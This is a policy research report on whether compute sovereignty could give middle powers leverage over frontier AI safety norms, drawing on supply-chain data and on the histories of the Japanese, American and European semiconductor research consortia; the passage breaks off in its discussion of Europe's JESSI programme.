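# Would chips of their own give middle powers a say in AI safety norms?

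## What do compute sovereignty, middle power and influence over safety norms mean?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips called AI accelerators, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, need the most compute, and nearly all of these developers are American or Chinese. Many other governments now spend money on data centres, and some on chips. They want the economic returns, and they fear that a foreign government could cut off their supply of compute. Some also hope that having their own compute will give them a say in how frontier developers test, secure and release models.

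Compute attracts this attention because chips are physical goods that can't be copied like data, algorithms and trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute useful for regulating AI: large clusters are easy to detect, sellers can exclude a buyer, the quantity can be measured, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. The same properties also help a state use compute to coerce another state.

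### The supply chain, from machines to products

The chain begins with chipmaking machines. Factories print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. American companies make other essential machines. Factories also need optics, measuring tools, wafers and materials, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists among the things that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American technology industry.

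The foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, comes next. According to Counterpoint Research, Taiwan's TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung had 6.4%, and China's SMIC was third. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90%.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, held 50% and 33% of this market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported by SamMobile (2026). In the wider market for working memory (DRAM), Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows the Chinese maker CXMT's share rising from 4% to 10% in a year.

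Chip design is mainly American. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use and orders them from TSMC. Google is the main exception among buyers. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's compute to chips Google designed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main contender, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

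The chips then go into data centres, which developers use to train models. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows, from Epoch's data, that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

The last stage of the chain is the product, which can be a chatbot, a cloud service that other companies rent, or a model inside a robot or a factory. American companies lead in general-purpose software, while China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to figures that Brookings cites. At this stage most other countries matter as customers, and the European Union is a very large one.

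Middle powers are therefore strong at the start of the chain and weak towards the end. Safety norms apply at the end, when a developer trains a model and decides whether to release it. A country that makes machines or memory has no direct say in that decision, so it needs some further way to turn its place in the chain into influence over the developer.

### Compute sovereignty as a ladder

Compute sovereignty is a state's ability to secure and direct the compute it needs without another state being able to take it away. It comes in degrees, and Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three levels in *AI Compute Sovereignty*: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. Domestic chipmaking adds a fourth level.

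| Rung | What the state gains | Who can still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres on home soil | Legal authority over the site | The home government of a foreign operator |
| Domestic owners | An operator that answers to its own courts | The government that controls chip exports, in practice the United States |
| Domestic chips | Accelerators of its own design | The governments behind the foundry, the memory and the design tools |
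| Domestic chipmaking | Its own foundries | The governments behind the machines, parts and materials |

The first rung is weak because a principle of international law lets a state claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American operators were behind 48% of them by value. The figure is rough because they could not identify the operator for a further 36% of the value. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data held abroad. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control, because the government still needs the company's cooperation or the means to force it.

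A domestically owned computing cluster can still depend on foreign chips, as Japan's Noetra project shows. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is building models for robotics and industry. Its planned cluster will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings believes will leave it exposed to American jurisdiction. Washington could refuse licences for the next generation of chips or attach conditions to them. Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" packages to governments worried about this kind of exposure, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such packages often shift dependence rather than remove it.

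A country that designs its own accelerators no longer depends on Nvidia, but it still needs someone to make them. The United States has unusually broad power over that manufacturing through its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. These controls limit how far even Huawei can scale up, although it has its own designs, a domestic foundry industry and a vast home market. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

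Even a country with its own foundry depends on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on imports for nearly all its critical minerals. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country can be self-sufficient across every layer, and recommends alliances and a range of suppliers instead.

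The ladder measures a state's exposure rather than its capacity, so a state with one small cluster of home-made chips would stand high on it and still be unable to train a frontier model. Compute alone also doesn't give a state control over models. In the formal model in *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), a country's autonomy over AI models depends partly on direct spending and partly on a term θ × D × C, where D is its capacity in data, C is its capacity in compute, and θ is the strength of the link between them. If either D or C is zero, the term is zero. This is an assumption, not a finding, but it is reasonable because a data centre can't be used to train a model without data and developers.

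Some definitions of sovereignty are much broader. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. That may suit a national strategy, but because it counts the capacity to regulate as part of sovereignty, it can't be used to ask whether sovereignty over chips strengthens a regulator.

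### Which states are middle powers

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines middle powers partly by their aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it, even though they cannot compete with the United States and China in the technology. It offers them four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing capacity with other countries, or hedging between suppliers.

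A narrower definition leaves out ambition and counts as a middle power any state or bloc that has real economic and institutional weight but hosts no frontier developer. Leicht comes close to this definition in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, where he places middle powers, as advanced economies, among the many countries that do not develop their own frontier systems. This definition is easier to check and does not assume that every such state wants a say in safety, but it leaves some borderline cases.

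Britain is the hardest case to classify, but it makes more sense to count it as a middle power. A literal reading of the definition would exclude it because Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, has its headquarters in London. But Google, which is based in California, bought DeepMind in 2014, so Britain hosts the researchers without controlling the company.

South Korea has a growing model industry. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and Brookings does not consider the Korean models equal to the best. Taiwan has no frontier developer, but it has the most important foundry in the world. It relies on the United States for its defence, so it cannot easily use its chips as a threat against Washington.

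The European Union is hard to classify for a different reason. Tanner and colleagues class it with the United States and China as a broad leader, because its member states between them lead in every layer except compute hardware. But this report is about compute hardware, and the ranking counts governance and talent as separate layers alongside it. The ranking also combines the strengths of 27 countries that do not always act together. When Washington set up the AI supply chain initiative Pax Silica, France at first opposed European participation, and the EU joined only in late June 2026. Still, as a bloc, the EU has more to bargain with than any other middle power.

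### What safety norms consist of, and who writes them

Safety norms are the rules and shared expectations, binding or not, about how developers test, secure, disclose, release or withhold frontier models. Companies write the most detailed ones themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with biological weapons, and the safeguards that apply once a model has them. Each company can change its own framework.

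Companies also control most testing before release. Government institutes test some models, largely by agreement with the developers. Britain set up the first such institute, now called the AI Security Institute, after hosting the AI Safety Summit of 2023. Incident reporting, the duty to tell an authority when something has gone wrong, is newer and based more on law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 includes such a duty, as does the EU AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models.

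The EU act is one of a few statutes that place wider duties on developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act is another, and Tanner and colleagues describe it as following the European model. Governments also negotiate voluntary commitments among themselves, such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its G7 presidency in 2023. American companies write most of the technical detail, but middle powers have written a good part of the binding law and convened much of the diplomacy without making AI chips of their own.

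### Four routes of influence

A state can shape these norms by building frontier models itself. It can then pass laws that govern its own developers, and foreign rivals may copy what those developers do. This route requires a very large amount of compute, and no middle power has managed it.

A state can also withhold an input that frontier developers need, such as lithography machines or memory, if it controls a chokepoint, which is a step in the supply chain that buyers cannot avoid. The state does not need data centres to do this.

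Setting conditions for market entry is the route the EU knows best. Global companies sometimes find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product, which is known as the Brussels effect. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". On that view, a regulator can resist pressure from a developer or the developer's government only if its own country or bloc has chips.

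The remaining route is persuasion, through evidence and diplomacy. A government that can find flaws in a model before its developer does has something useful to offer and doesn't need to make threats. Tanner and colleagues credit Britain's talent and research with strengthening its standing in AI safety and evaluation, even though it depends on foreign chips, cloud companies and frontier models.

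### Weaponized interdependence

Much of the writing on chips as a source of power draws on *Weaponised interdependence*, an article about banks and the internet. Farrell and Newman (2019) start from the observation that a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic in global networks, because new participants tend to join where many others already are and the service is most useful. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them.

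A government can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use requires legal or physical authority over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies able to use that authority. Where several states share control of the hubs, they have to coordinate. In one of Farrell and Newman's two cases, SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, has its headquarters in Belgium, so the United States could exploit it fully only with its allies' agreement. In the other, the internet, the United States could gather information alone because the main companies were American, but it lacked the domestic institutions to order other countries off the network.

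Farrell and Newman name the EU, along with the United States and increasingly China, among the few powers able to use this kind of power. They distinguish it from two older forms of economic power. A state has market power when foreign companies want its customers. Bilateral dependence exists when one country buys something from another and has no substitute. The EU's regulatory influence is market power, and it would survive even if Europe controlled no hub in the chip trade.

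Ereli calls compute almost a textbook case of weaponized interdependence. The description fits cloud services and access to models, which a provider can switch off within hours, but it fits hardware less well. A company that sells a chip outright sees little of what the buyer does with it, and a chip that has already arrived keeps working after the seller's government changes its mind. A ban on chips or machines mostly hurts the next generation of data centres, which gives the target time to find substitutes or retaliate.

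### Testing a claim of leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another actor's conduct because it would lose more by refusing than by agreeing. Suppose that compliance would cost the target C, that the threatened action would do it damage D, and that the target puts the chance of that action at p. It has reason to give way only if p × D is greater than C. For a frontier developer or its government C may be very large, since delaying a model can mean losing ground to a rival. Three questions follow for any supposed lever:

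1. Is the threat credible? If nobody expects the state to act, p is close to zero and the size of D hardly matters.
2. Does refusal cost the target more than the threatener? A supplier that stops selling loses its revenue, and a regulator that closes its market deprives its own citizens of the product.
3. Can the target retaliate? Retaliation adds to the threatener's losses, and a target that knows this will lower its estimate of p.

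China's export controls on rare earths did well on the first two, because China actually imposed them and American industry had few other suppliers. Tanner and colleagues count them as successful leverage that Beijing could use again.

Middle powers have more trouble with the third. Brookings expects that even a carefully framed joint effort to build capacity could lead the United States to respond with licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security ties, or trade measures on semiconductors. Owning chips gives a middle power nothing that a frontier developer needs, so it creates no threat of its own. But it may make other threats, such as a market ban or an export refusal, easier to carry out, because the state would have something to fall back on if it lost the best foreign models.

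### Access and safety are different prizes

Most proposals for middle powers aim to secure access to advanced AI or compute. Chatham House suggests trading specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term use of advanced models or compute. Forethought proposes that middle powers help the United States against China in return for continued access to frontier AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* says foreign governments will "think twice" about cutting off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. That may be right, but a government could hesitate to cut off access without agreeing to change how its companies' models are tested.

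The United Arab Emirates has gained access but has little say over the terms. Under a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, the Emirates own the physical infrastructure and Microsoft runs it. Tanner and colleagues note that many decisions on governance, compliance and security pass to the American side. Britain is closer to the opposite position, with a respected testing institute but no guarantee of supply. Access and influence can also compete, since a government that uses its bargaining power to guarantee supply has less left to ask for an outside test or a delayed release.

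## Did the Japanese and American chip consortia work?

Governments worried about depending on foreign chips long before anyone trained large AI models. In the 1970s Japanese leaders feared IBM, and in the 1980s American leaders feared Japan. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) recall that people at the time asked how a country could build an electronics industry without a strong semiconductor industry of its own. Both governments responded with research consortia, in which competing firms share research, often with public money. Japan's VLSI (very large-scale integration) project came first, named for the packing of many thousands of transistors onto one chip. The United States followed with SEMATECH, and in the 1990s Japan tried again with several new consortia, including ASET.

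People who say that a consortium worked may mean that its researchers solved the technical problems they took on, that its members got more out of their research budgets, that the country's firms gained world market share, or that the country gained enough political influence to change the conduct of foreign firms or governments. Most of the literature is about the first three, but political influence matters most for safety norms.

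The figures below come from Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*.

| Consortium | Years with public money | Average yearly budget | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project | 1976–1980 | $70 million | 40% |
| SEMATECH | 1987–1996 | $200 million, falling to $180 million | 50% |
| ASET | from 1996 | $70 million | 100%, apart from firms' indirect costs |

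### The VLSI project

*From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) is the fullest early account, based on interviews with participants and the project's internal records. According to Sakakibara, the idea came from politicians. In 1975, amid rumours that IBM would soon launch a "future system" of computers built on much denser chips, leaders of Japan's ruling party wanted the country's computer makers to work together in one laboratory. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was sceptical. So were the companies, which wanted subsidies without interference, but they gave in because they could not get the money any other way.

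Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part. The project spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, and the state provided 43% of that in interest-free loans. The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* puts the public share at 60%. The lower figure is more likely, since Sakakibara had the internal records and Ham and colleagues give almost the same number.

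About 100 researchers worked together in a wing of NEC's laboratories in Kawasaki, a site the firms had argued over for half a year. Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from a government laboratory, ran the research. He listed the people he wanted and asked the companies to lend them. He divided them into six teams, each with members from several companies, and gave three of the teams the same broad task of drawing finer circuit lines on silicon. The project's managing director, a retired MITI official named Masato Nebashi, spent many evenings drinking with the researchers to get people from rival firms talking to each other.

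Choosing the research topics took about a year. Tarui later said that the laboratory succeeded partly because it kept to "fundamental and common problems", according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. The laboratory worked on lithography and silicon crystals, which every member needed, and left out circuit design, which was too close to the products the members competed to sell. Two other groups of laboratories did the applied work, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba. The joint laboratory became famous, but according to the National Academies' account, most of the research took place in the companies' own laboratories.

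The technical results were good. The researchers built machines that used electron beams to draw lines one micrometre wide or less, and the project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Only 16% of the applications named inventors from more than one company, so even in this joint project most invention happened within individual firms. Japan also came to rely less on foreign chipmaking equipment. Imports fell from 70–80% of the Japanese market in the project's first years to about 50% in 1980.

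### How much of Japan's memory lead came from the project?

Japanese firms trailed American ones in the 4-kilobit and 16-kilobit generations of memory chips but took the largest share of the world market at 64 kilobits, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. By the mid-1980s they had overtaken American firms in memory as a whole. The timing fits the project well, and the project plausibly helped through its work on lithography. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura 2009) explains that the productivity of a memory factory then depended heavily on lithography. Memory chips were also a commodity with one worldwide specification. Buyers chose by price and reliability, so a firm with better manufacturing could win without a better design.

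But other things changed besides the project. The state telephone company, NTT, had started its own VLSI programme in 1975. In 1974, two years before the joint laboratory opened, Kiyoo Ito at Hitachi came up with one of the designs behind the later lead, a memory cell layout that reduced electrical noise. The spending was large for Japan but not for the industry. Sakakibara reports that Bell Laboratories in the United States was said to be committing 1,500 people and $117 million to the same technology, and the head of Texas Instruments said his company could bear Japan's level of spending alone.

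Most observers credit the project with a large part in Japan's rise, but historians have not settled the matter. Fransman's *The Market and Beyond* (1992) is the best-known revisionist assessment. The sceptical case is reasonable, because the firms did much of the work separately and NTT did a lot in parallel. Nobody can measure the effect properly, because nearly all of Japan's leading computer-chip makers took part, leaving no good comparison group. The project probably helped Japan take the lead sooner by giving five capable firms better machines at the right time, but they would probably have caught up without it.

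American companies called the project unfair competition and complained that they could not use its patents. In January 1980 MITI gave way and announced that it would license the patents to American firms. The project remained a grievance in the trade disputes of the following decade, so in this case a successful chip programme gave foreigners a reason to put pressure on Japan.

### Why ASET got so little credit

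Japan's chip industry slumped in the 1990s, and policymakers tried to repeat the VLSI project. ASET, the Association of Super-Advanced Electronics Technologies, began in 1996 and received $100 million from MITI in its first year. Its first phase included eight semiconductor projects, on subjects such as electron-beam writing, X-ray lithography and cleaning chip surfaces. The projects led to 1,288 technical disclosures, 246 patent applications and 101 registered patents. Fujimura calls the research results satisfactory but asks why the projects "received little appreciation".

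Part of his answer is that the equipment makers had no direct role in the research, even though chipmakers expected to use most of the results through better manufacturing equipment. Japanese chipmakers had told their suppliers what to build in the 1980s, and they kept doing so after the suppliers knew more than they did about some manufacturing steps.

Chipmaking had also become harder to divide into separate research problems. During the VLSI project, researchers could improve a lithography machine without thinking much about the other steps in the factory. By the late 1990s the steps affected each other. Copper wiring, for example, requires a factory to polish copper and a fragile insulating material at the same speed, so the makers of the polisher, the insulator and the chip need to exchange information. Japan's consortia were badly organised for this. Two of them, MIRAI and Selete, worked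 in the same building but did nearly the same research on insulating materials, because their researchers learned about each other's results only at open seminars and conferences.

Selete and a third consortium, ASPLA, also had an incentive problem. They worked on chip generations that their members were about to sell, so most members ran their own development in parallel and kept the important work in-house. The public funding produced patents, but Japanese firms still lost ground to Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers, and many left the memory business. Patent counts are therefore weak evidence of whether a consortium has helped an industry.

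### SEMATECH's change of purpose

Fourteen American companies, among them Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH in 1987 and 1988. A Pentagon advisory board had warned that the decline of American chipmakers could endanger national security, and the Defense Department agreed to pay half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Small firms complained that these terms were harder on them than on Intel. Foreign-owned firms could not join, and SEMATECH turned away at least one Japanese applicant in 1988.

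SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from selling chips. It originally planned to develop better ways of making them at a shared facility in Austin, Texas, and pass the knowledge on to its members. This soon ran into the same difficulty as Selete and ASPLA. Members competed on their manufacturing processes and did not want to share them, so SEMATECH turned to equipment, which they all bought. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years, out of a budget of $233 million in 1991.

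Some members disliked the change. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had strayed from developing advanced processes and was giving cash to equipment companies. The change also made it harder to keep the benefits inside the group. Under the original rules, an equipment maker that SEMATECH had helped could not sell the resulting machine to non-members for a year. SEMATECH suspended that rule in late 1991 after strong criticism, leaving members with an option to buy new machines six to nine months before everyone else.

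The federal subsidy ended in 1996, after the government had spent about $850 million. SEMATECH survived on more private money, which rose from about $90 million a year in the last years of the subsidy to the whole budget of $160 million in 1997 and 1998. Some of the increase came from new foreign members, who had first joined for a project on larger silicon wafers. In 1998 Hyundai, Philips, Siemens, STMicroelectronics and Taiwan's TSMC joined a new subsidiary, International SEMATECH, but no Japanese firm did. Some in Washington worried that know-how bought with federal money would leak abroad, so the foreign members needed written permission to use unpublished data from the subsidised years.

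SEMATECH has a good reputation for its technical results. Clark McFadden, opening a panel in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), said it had met its technology goals. But economists have disagreed about whether it made its members' research more productive.

### Did SEMATECH save its members money or make them do more research?

Irwin and Klenow set out two hypotheses about why firms would join. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, some research helps competitors as much as the firm that pays for it, so each firm would like to leave such research to others, and a consortium binds them all to contribute. If SEMATECH did this, members' total research spending should have risen, by up to 1% of sales. There would also be a good case for a subsidy, because firms might otherwise drop out and let the others pay.

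The "sharing" hypothesis is that the members had been paying for the same research fourteen times over and could now do it once. Total spending should then fall. Irwin and Klenow treat a firm's effective research as the sum of its own research and the useful part of SEMATECH's:

effective research = own research + 2 × θ × members' total contributions

The factor of 2 reflects the government's matching of each dollar that members paid in. θ is how much a dollar of SEMATECH's research is worth to a member, relative to a dollar of the member's own research. Suppose that fourteen equal members each pay in 1% of sales and that θ is 0.1. The pool then replaces research that would have cost each member 2.8% of its sales. Since each member paid in 1%, its total research spending falls by 1.8% of sales, while its effective research stays the same. On this hypothesis, firms have good reason to cooperate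 even without public money.

To see which was closer to the truth, Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at member and non-member firms. They used accounts from 71 American semiconductor firms between 1970 and 1993, including six of the fourteen members. They controlled for permanent differences between firms, industry-wide changes from year to year, each firm's age and its spending the year before. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in the share of sales spent on research. At the members' 1991 sales, a fall of 1.4 points equals about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

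Irwin and Klenow concluded that sharing explained the results better than commitment. This weakens the case for the subsidy, because it means that SEMATECH was useful in a way that firms could have paid for themselves. But the comparison between members and non-members has limits, some of which Irwin and Klenow point out. Firms chose to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the controls missed. If SEMATECH also changed what non-members spent, the method would not detect it. The estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to be of much use.

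In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) object to both the reasoning and the data. They argue that sharing can lead to more research. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting on their own products, and the total cost is too high for either company alone. If they split the preliminary work, both may go ahead with research that neither would have done otherwise. Irwin and Klenow's equation rules this out because it treats SEMATECH's research as a substitute for the firm's own. Sharing also doesn't remove the case for a subsidy, because an inventor rarely captures the full value of an invention, even when no competitor can copy it. Firms may therefore still do less research than would be best for society.

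The data had more basic problems. Only 11 of the 71 firms made a broad range of chips, as all six SEMATECH members did, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang also found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets in their published tables. When Flamm and Wang reran the same data, one coefficient published as −1.04 came out at −0.01.

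They then made their own estimates. When they limited the original data to firms that made or designed integrated circuits and gave larger firms more weight, they found that membership lowered research spending by about 2% of sales in the long run, a statistically significant result. Next they added 46 firms and extended the period to 1998, which should have made the estimates more precise but made them less so. The weighted estimates of the long-run fall now ranged from 4% to almost 9% of sales. The upper end is hard to believe, since members spent only about 11% of sales on research. When they used a method that deals better with the link between one year's spending and the next, they could not distinguish the effect before 1998 from zero. Most of their estimates for the equipment and materials suppliers that worked with SEMATECH were positive, but too uncertain to show that these suppliers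 did more research.

Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this does not settle whether the subsidy was justified. They are certain only that many members found SEMATECH worth the money, because those members kept paying after the subsidy ended. Their continued payments are good evidence that SEMATECH was valuable to them, but don't show whether it was valuable to taxpayers. Flamm was himself one of the officials who had shaped the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms.

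Flamm and Wang describe two other evaluations. Link, Teece and Finan asked member companies what they had gained from a sample of projects finished by April 1993 and calculated a private rate of return. They counted a benefit as zero when a company would not put a number on it, so their estimate is probably too low. But few companies had kept track of the benefits, so the answers they did give are somewhat doubtful. Intel estimated that it had saved $200–300 million through better production, while paying about $17 million a year.

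Horrigan instead looked at how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced a technical result. Prices rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They changed little for firms that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and AMD, and there was some sign that non-members gained. Investors apparently expected much of the benefit to reach the companies that used chips. If a country pays for a consortium but most of those companies are abroad, much of the benefit may go abroad too.

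### Evidence from many consortia at once

A study of a single consortium cannot show which features made it succeed or fail. Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), had usable data on about 145 government-sponsored consortia that Japan set up between 1980 and 1992, in many industries. The VLSI project began too early to be included. The Japanese patent office identified the kinds of patent that matched each consortium's goals, so Branstetter and Sakakibara could count how many of these patents each member applied for before, during and after the project, and compare members with similar firms that had not joined.

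Consortium members did slightly better than non-members. In the strictest comparison the gain was about 5%, measured by US patents, which Japanese firms sought only for their more promising ideas. The gains looked much larger in simpler comparisons. Firms also seem to have held back some patents until a consortium was ending, probably because the government often assigned patents from joint research to the consortium rather than the firm.

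The differences between consortia are more useful than the average. Members gained more when they worked in similar technologies, which Branstetter and Sakakibara measured by how closely the members' patent portfolios matched. This fits the theory that consortia help most where firms have a lot to learn from each other. Members also gained more when their research managers described the joint work as basic. Competition in the same product markets seemed to reduce the gains, but this result was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Theory predicts such a reduction because rivals pass lower costs on to customers, and so have less reason to invest together.

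The amount of money made surprisingly little difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara think a consortium's design matters more than its budget, though they admit that their budget data were rough, and such errors can hide a real effect. Patents are also a poor guide to commercial success, as ASET shows. Still, the findings agree well with what happened at the VLSI laboratory and at SEMATECH, where members cooperated best on problems they shared and did not compete over.

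### Other causes of the American recovery

American chipmakers recovered after SEMATECH opened, and many people in the industry gave it some of the credit. Irwin and Klenow list three other changes from the same period. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. The United States had signed a semiconductor trade agreement with Japan in 1986, which reduced the pressure from Japanese competitors. The market was also moving from memory chips, where Japan was strong, to microprocessors, where Intel and other American firms led.

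The timing also counts against SEMATECH as the main cause of the recovery. The industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started work and had not yet settled on a strategy. If SEMATECH had helped by producing new technology, profits should have recovered later, and if it had helped by saving research costs, they should have improved less.

The move to microprocessors probably did more in the long run. Their share of American semiconductor shipments rose from 29% in 1995 to over 46% by 2004, according to Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. SEMATECH's work on manufacturing helped to make these chips, but it did not help design them or create the demand for personal computers. Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers then took over much of the memory business from Japan, which improved America's position relative to Japan without any American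 firm having to do better. SEMATECH may well have contributed to the recovery, most plausibly by helping equipment suppliers through a bad period. Nobody has established how much it contributed, and the other causes together are large enough to explain most of the recovery.

### Influence over standards

SEMATECH gained one kind of influence, although neither government set up its consortium to change how foreigners behaved. From 1992 it led the industry in writing a "roadmap" of which technologies chipmakers would need and when. New generations of chips had arrived about every three years, and SEMATECH wanted one every two. The industry reached that pace in the 1990s, partly because of stronger competition. The American roadmap then became an international one, supported by industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Flamm says that no other global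 high-technology industry coordinates its new manufacturing methods in such detail.

The move to 300 mm wafers shows where this influence came from. When IBM led the industry's earlier move to 200 mm wafers, factories ended up with ten different systems for carrying them. For 300 mm wafers, SEMATECH's international project and Japan's Selete agreed to accept only two. Equipment makers had to support both systems because the two groups' members made most of the world's chips. Ham and colleagues attribute this influence to the chipmakers' combined buying power and the equipment makers' need for technical guidance. The equipment makers also carried much of the risk. When a downturn delayed the new wafers, those that had tried hardest to keep to the timetable lost the most.

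This was real influence over an industry's rules, and it crossed borders, but it belonged to large, expert customers who could tell their suppliers what they would buy. Owning chips would not make a middle power that kind of customer for a frontier AI developer. The rules were also easier to agree on than many safety norms would be, because common wafer carriers saved chipmakers money, whereas a rule that delays a model's release burdens the developer.

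### The conditions for success

The first condition is that members work on problems they share but do not compete over. The VLSI laboratory chose such problems from the start, and SEMATECH turned to them after its members refused to share their processes. Countries developing AI accelerators together would have to choose similar problems. Basic work on packaging, materials or testing would be easier to share than the design of a chip that each member hoped to sell.

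Consortia also need to involve the people who will use their results. SEMATECH paid equipment makers and sent its members' engineers to work with them, while ASET left equipment makers out of its research and got less from it. Involving users has become more important as the steps in a chip factory have come to depend on each other. Making an advanced accelerator today is much closer to the copper-wiring problem of the 1990s than to the lithography problem of the 1970s.

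A clear target helps too. Everyone in the VLSI project knew that the aim was to catch up with IBM and that they had about four years. Sakakibara thinks this kept the researchers focused, and that the time limit kept cooperation in research from turning into collusion in the market. Catching up is easier to plan than moving ahead, because the leader has already shown what is possible. Middle powers would have this advantage in AI chips, but today's leader releases new products much faster than IBM did.

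The last condition is the hardest to create with a subsidy. Both countries already had large chip firms with their own laboratories, factories and customers. The six SEMATECH members in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, roughly ten times SEMATECH's budget, so they had plenty of engineers who could use its results. The five Japanese firms also made computers and other electronic equipment that could use the new chips. South Korea and Taiwan have chip firms on this scale today, but most middle powers do not. A consortium can make strong firms somewhat better, but neither country's experience shows that it can create them. Japan is now trying to create one in advanced chipmaking, a new company called Rapidus.

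## What did Europe's joint chip programmes achieve?

European governments started later than those of Japan and the United States, but they also had large chipmakers to work with: Philips in the Netherlands, Siemens in Germany and the Franco-Italian company SGS-Thomson (now STMicroelectronics). Philips and Siemens also made equipment that used the chips. After nearly four decades of joint programmes, Europe still has about a tenth of the world chip market or less. Within the industry, it is strongest in the machines that make chips, and this strength is only partly due to the joint programmes.

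### JESSI, 1989–1996

The Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI) grew out of talks among French, Dutch and German industrialists. It began work in June 1989 under EUREKA, a framework in which European governments fund their own companies' share of joint research. *Physics Today* reported in 1990 that JESSI's stated mission was to put Europe "back in the running in the world microelectronics market". Its technical target was to make chips with 0.3-micrometre features competitively, when 1 micrometre was normal. The trade news service Tech Monitor put the approved funding at $4 billion over eight years, an average of $500 million a year, which was two and a half times SEMATECH's peak annual budget.

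JESSI had no joint laboratory. The companies and research institutes worked at their own sites, and a small office in Munich coordinated them. Cees Krijgsman, who chaired the board, thought this made the companies fully committed, though it meant that "everybody has to travel a lot". One of the four subprogrammes covered manufacturing equipment and materials, and another covered applications, so JESSI included the suppliers that Japan's ASET later left out.

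By late 1993 JESSI's members were pleased with the results and wanted more public money after 1996. Pasquale Pistorio, president of SGS-Thomson and a JESSI board member, told a trade show that the members had closed the technology gap with non-European suppliers in the main type of logic chip. According to Tech Monitor (1993), he also said that European suppliers' share of the world market had stopped falling, at around 10%. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim had some support, since his company expected to be one of the few manufacturers producing 0.5-micrometre chips in quantity the following year.

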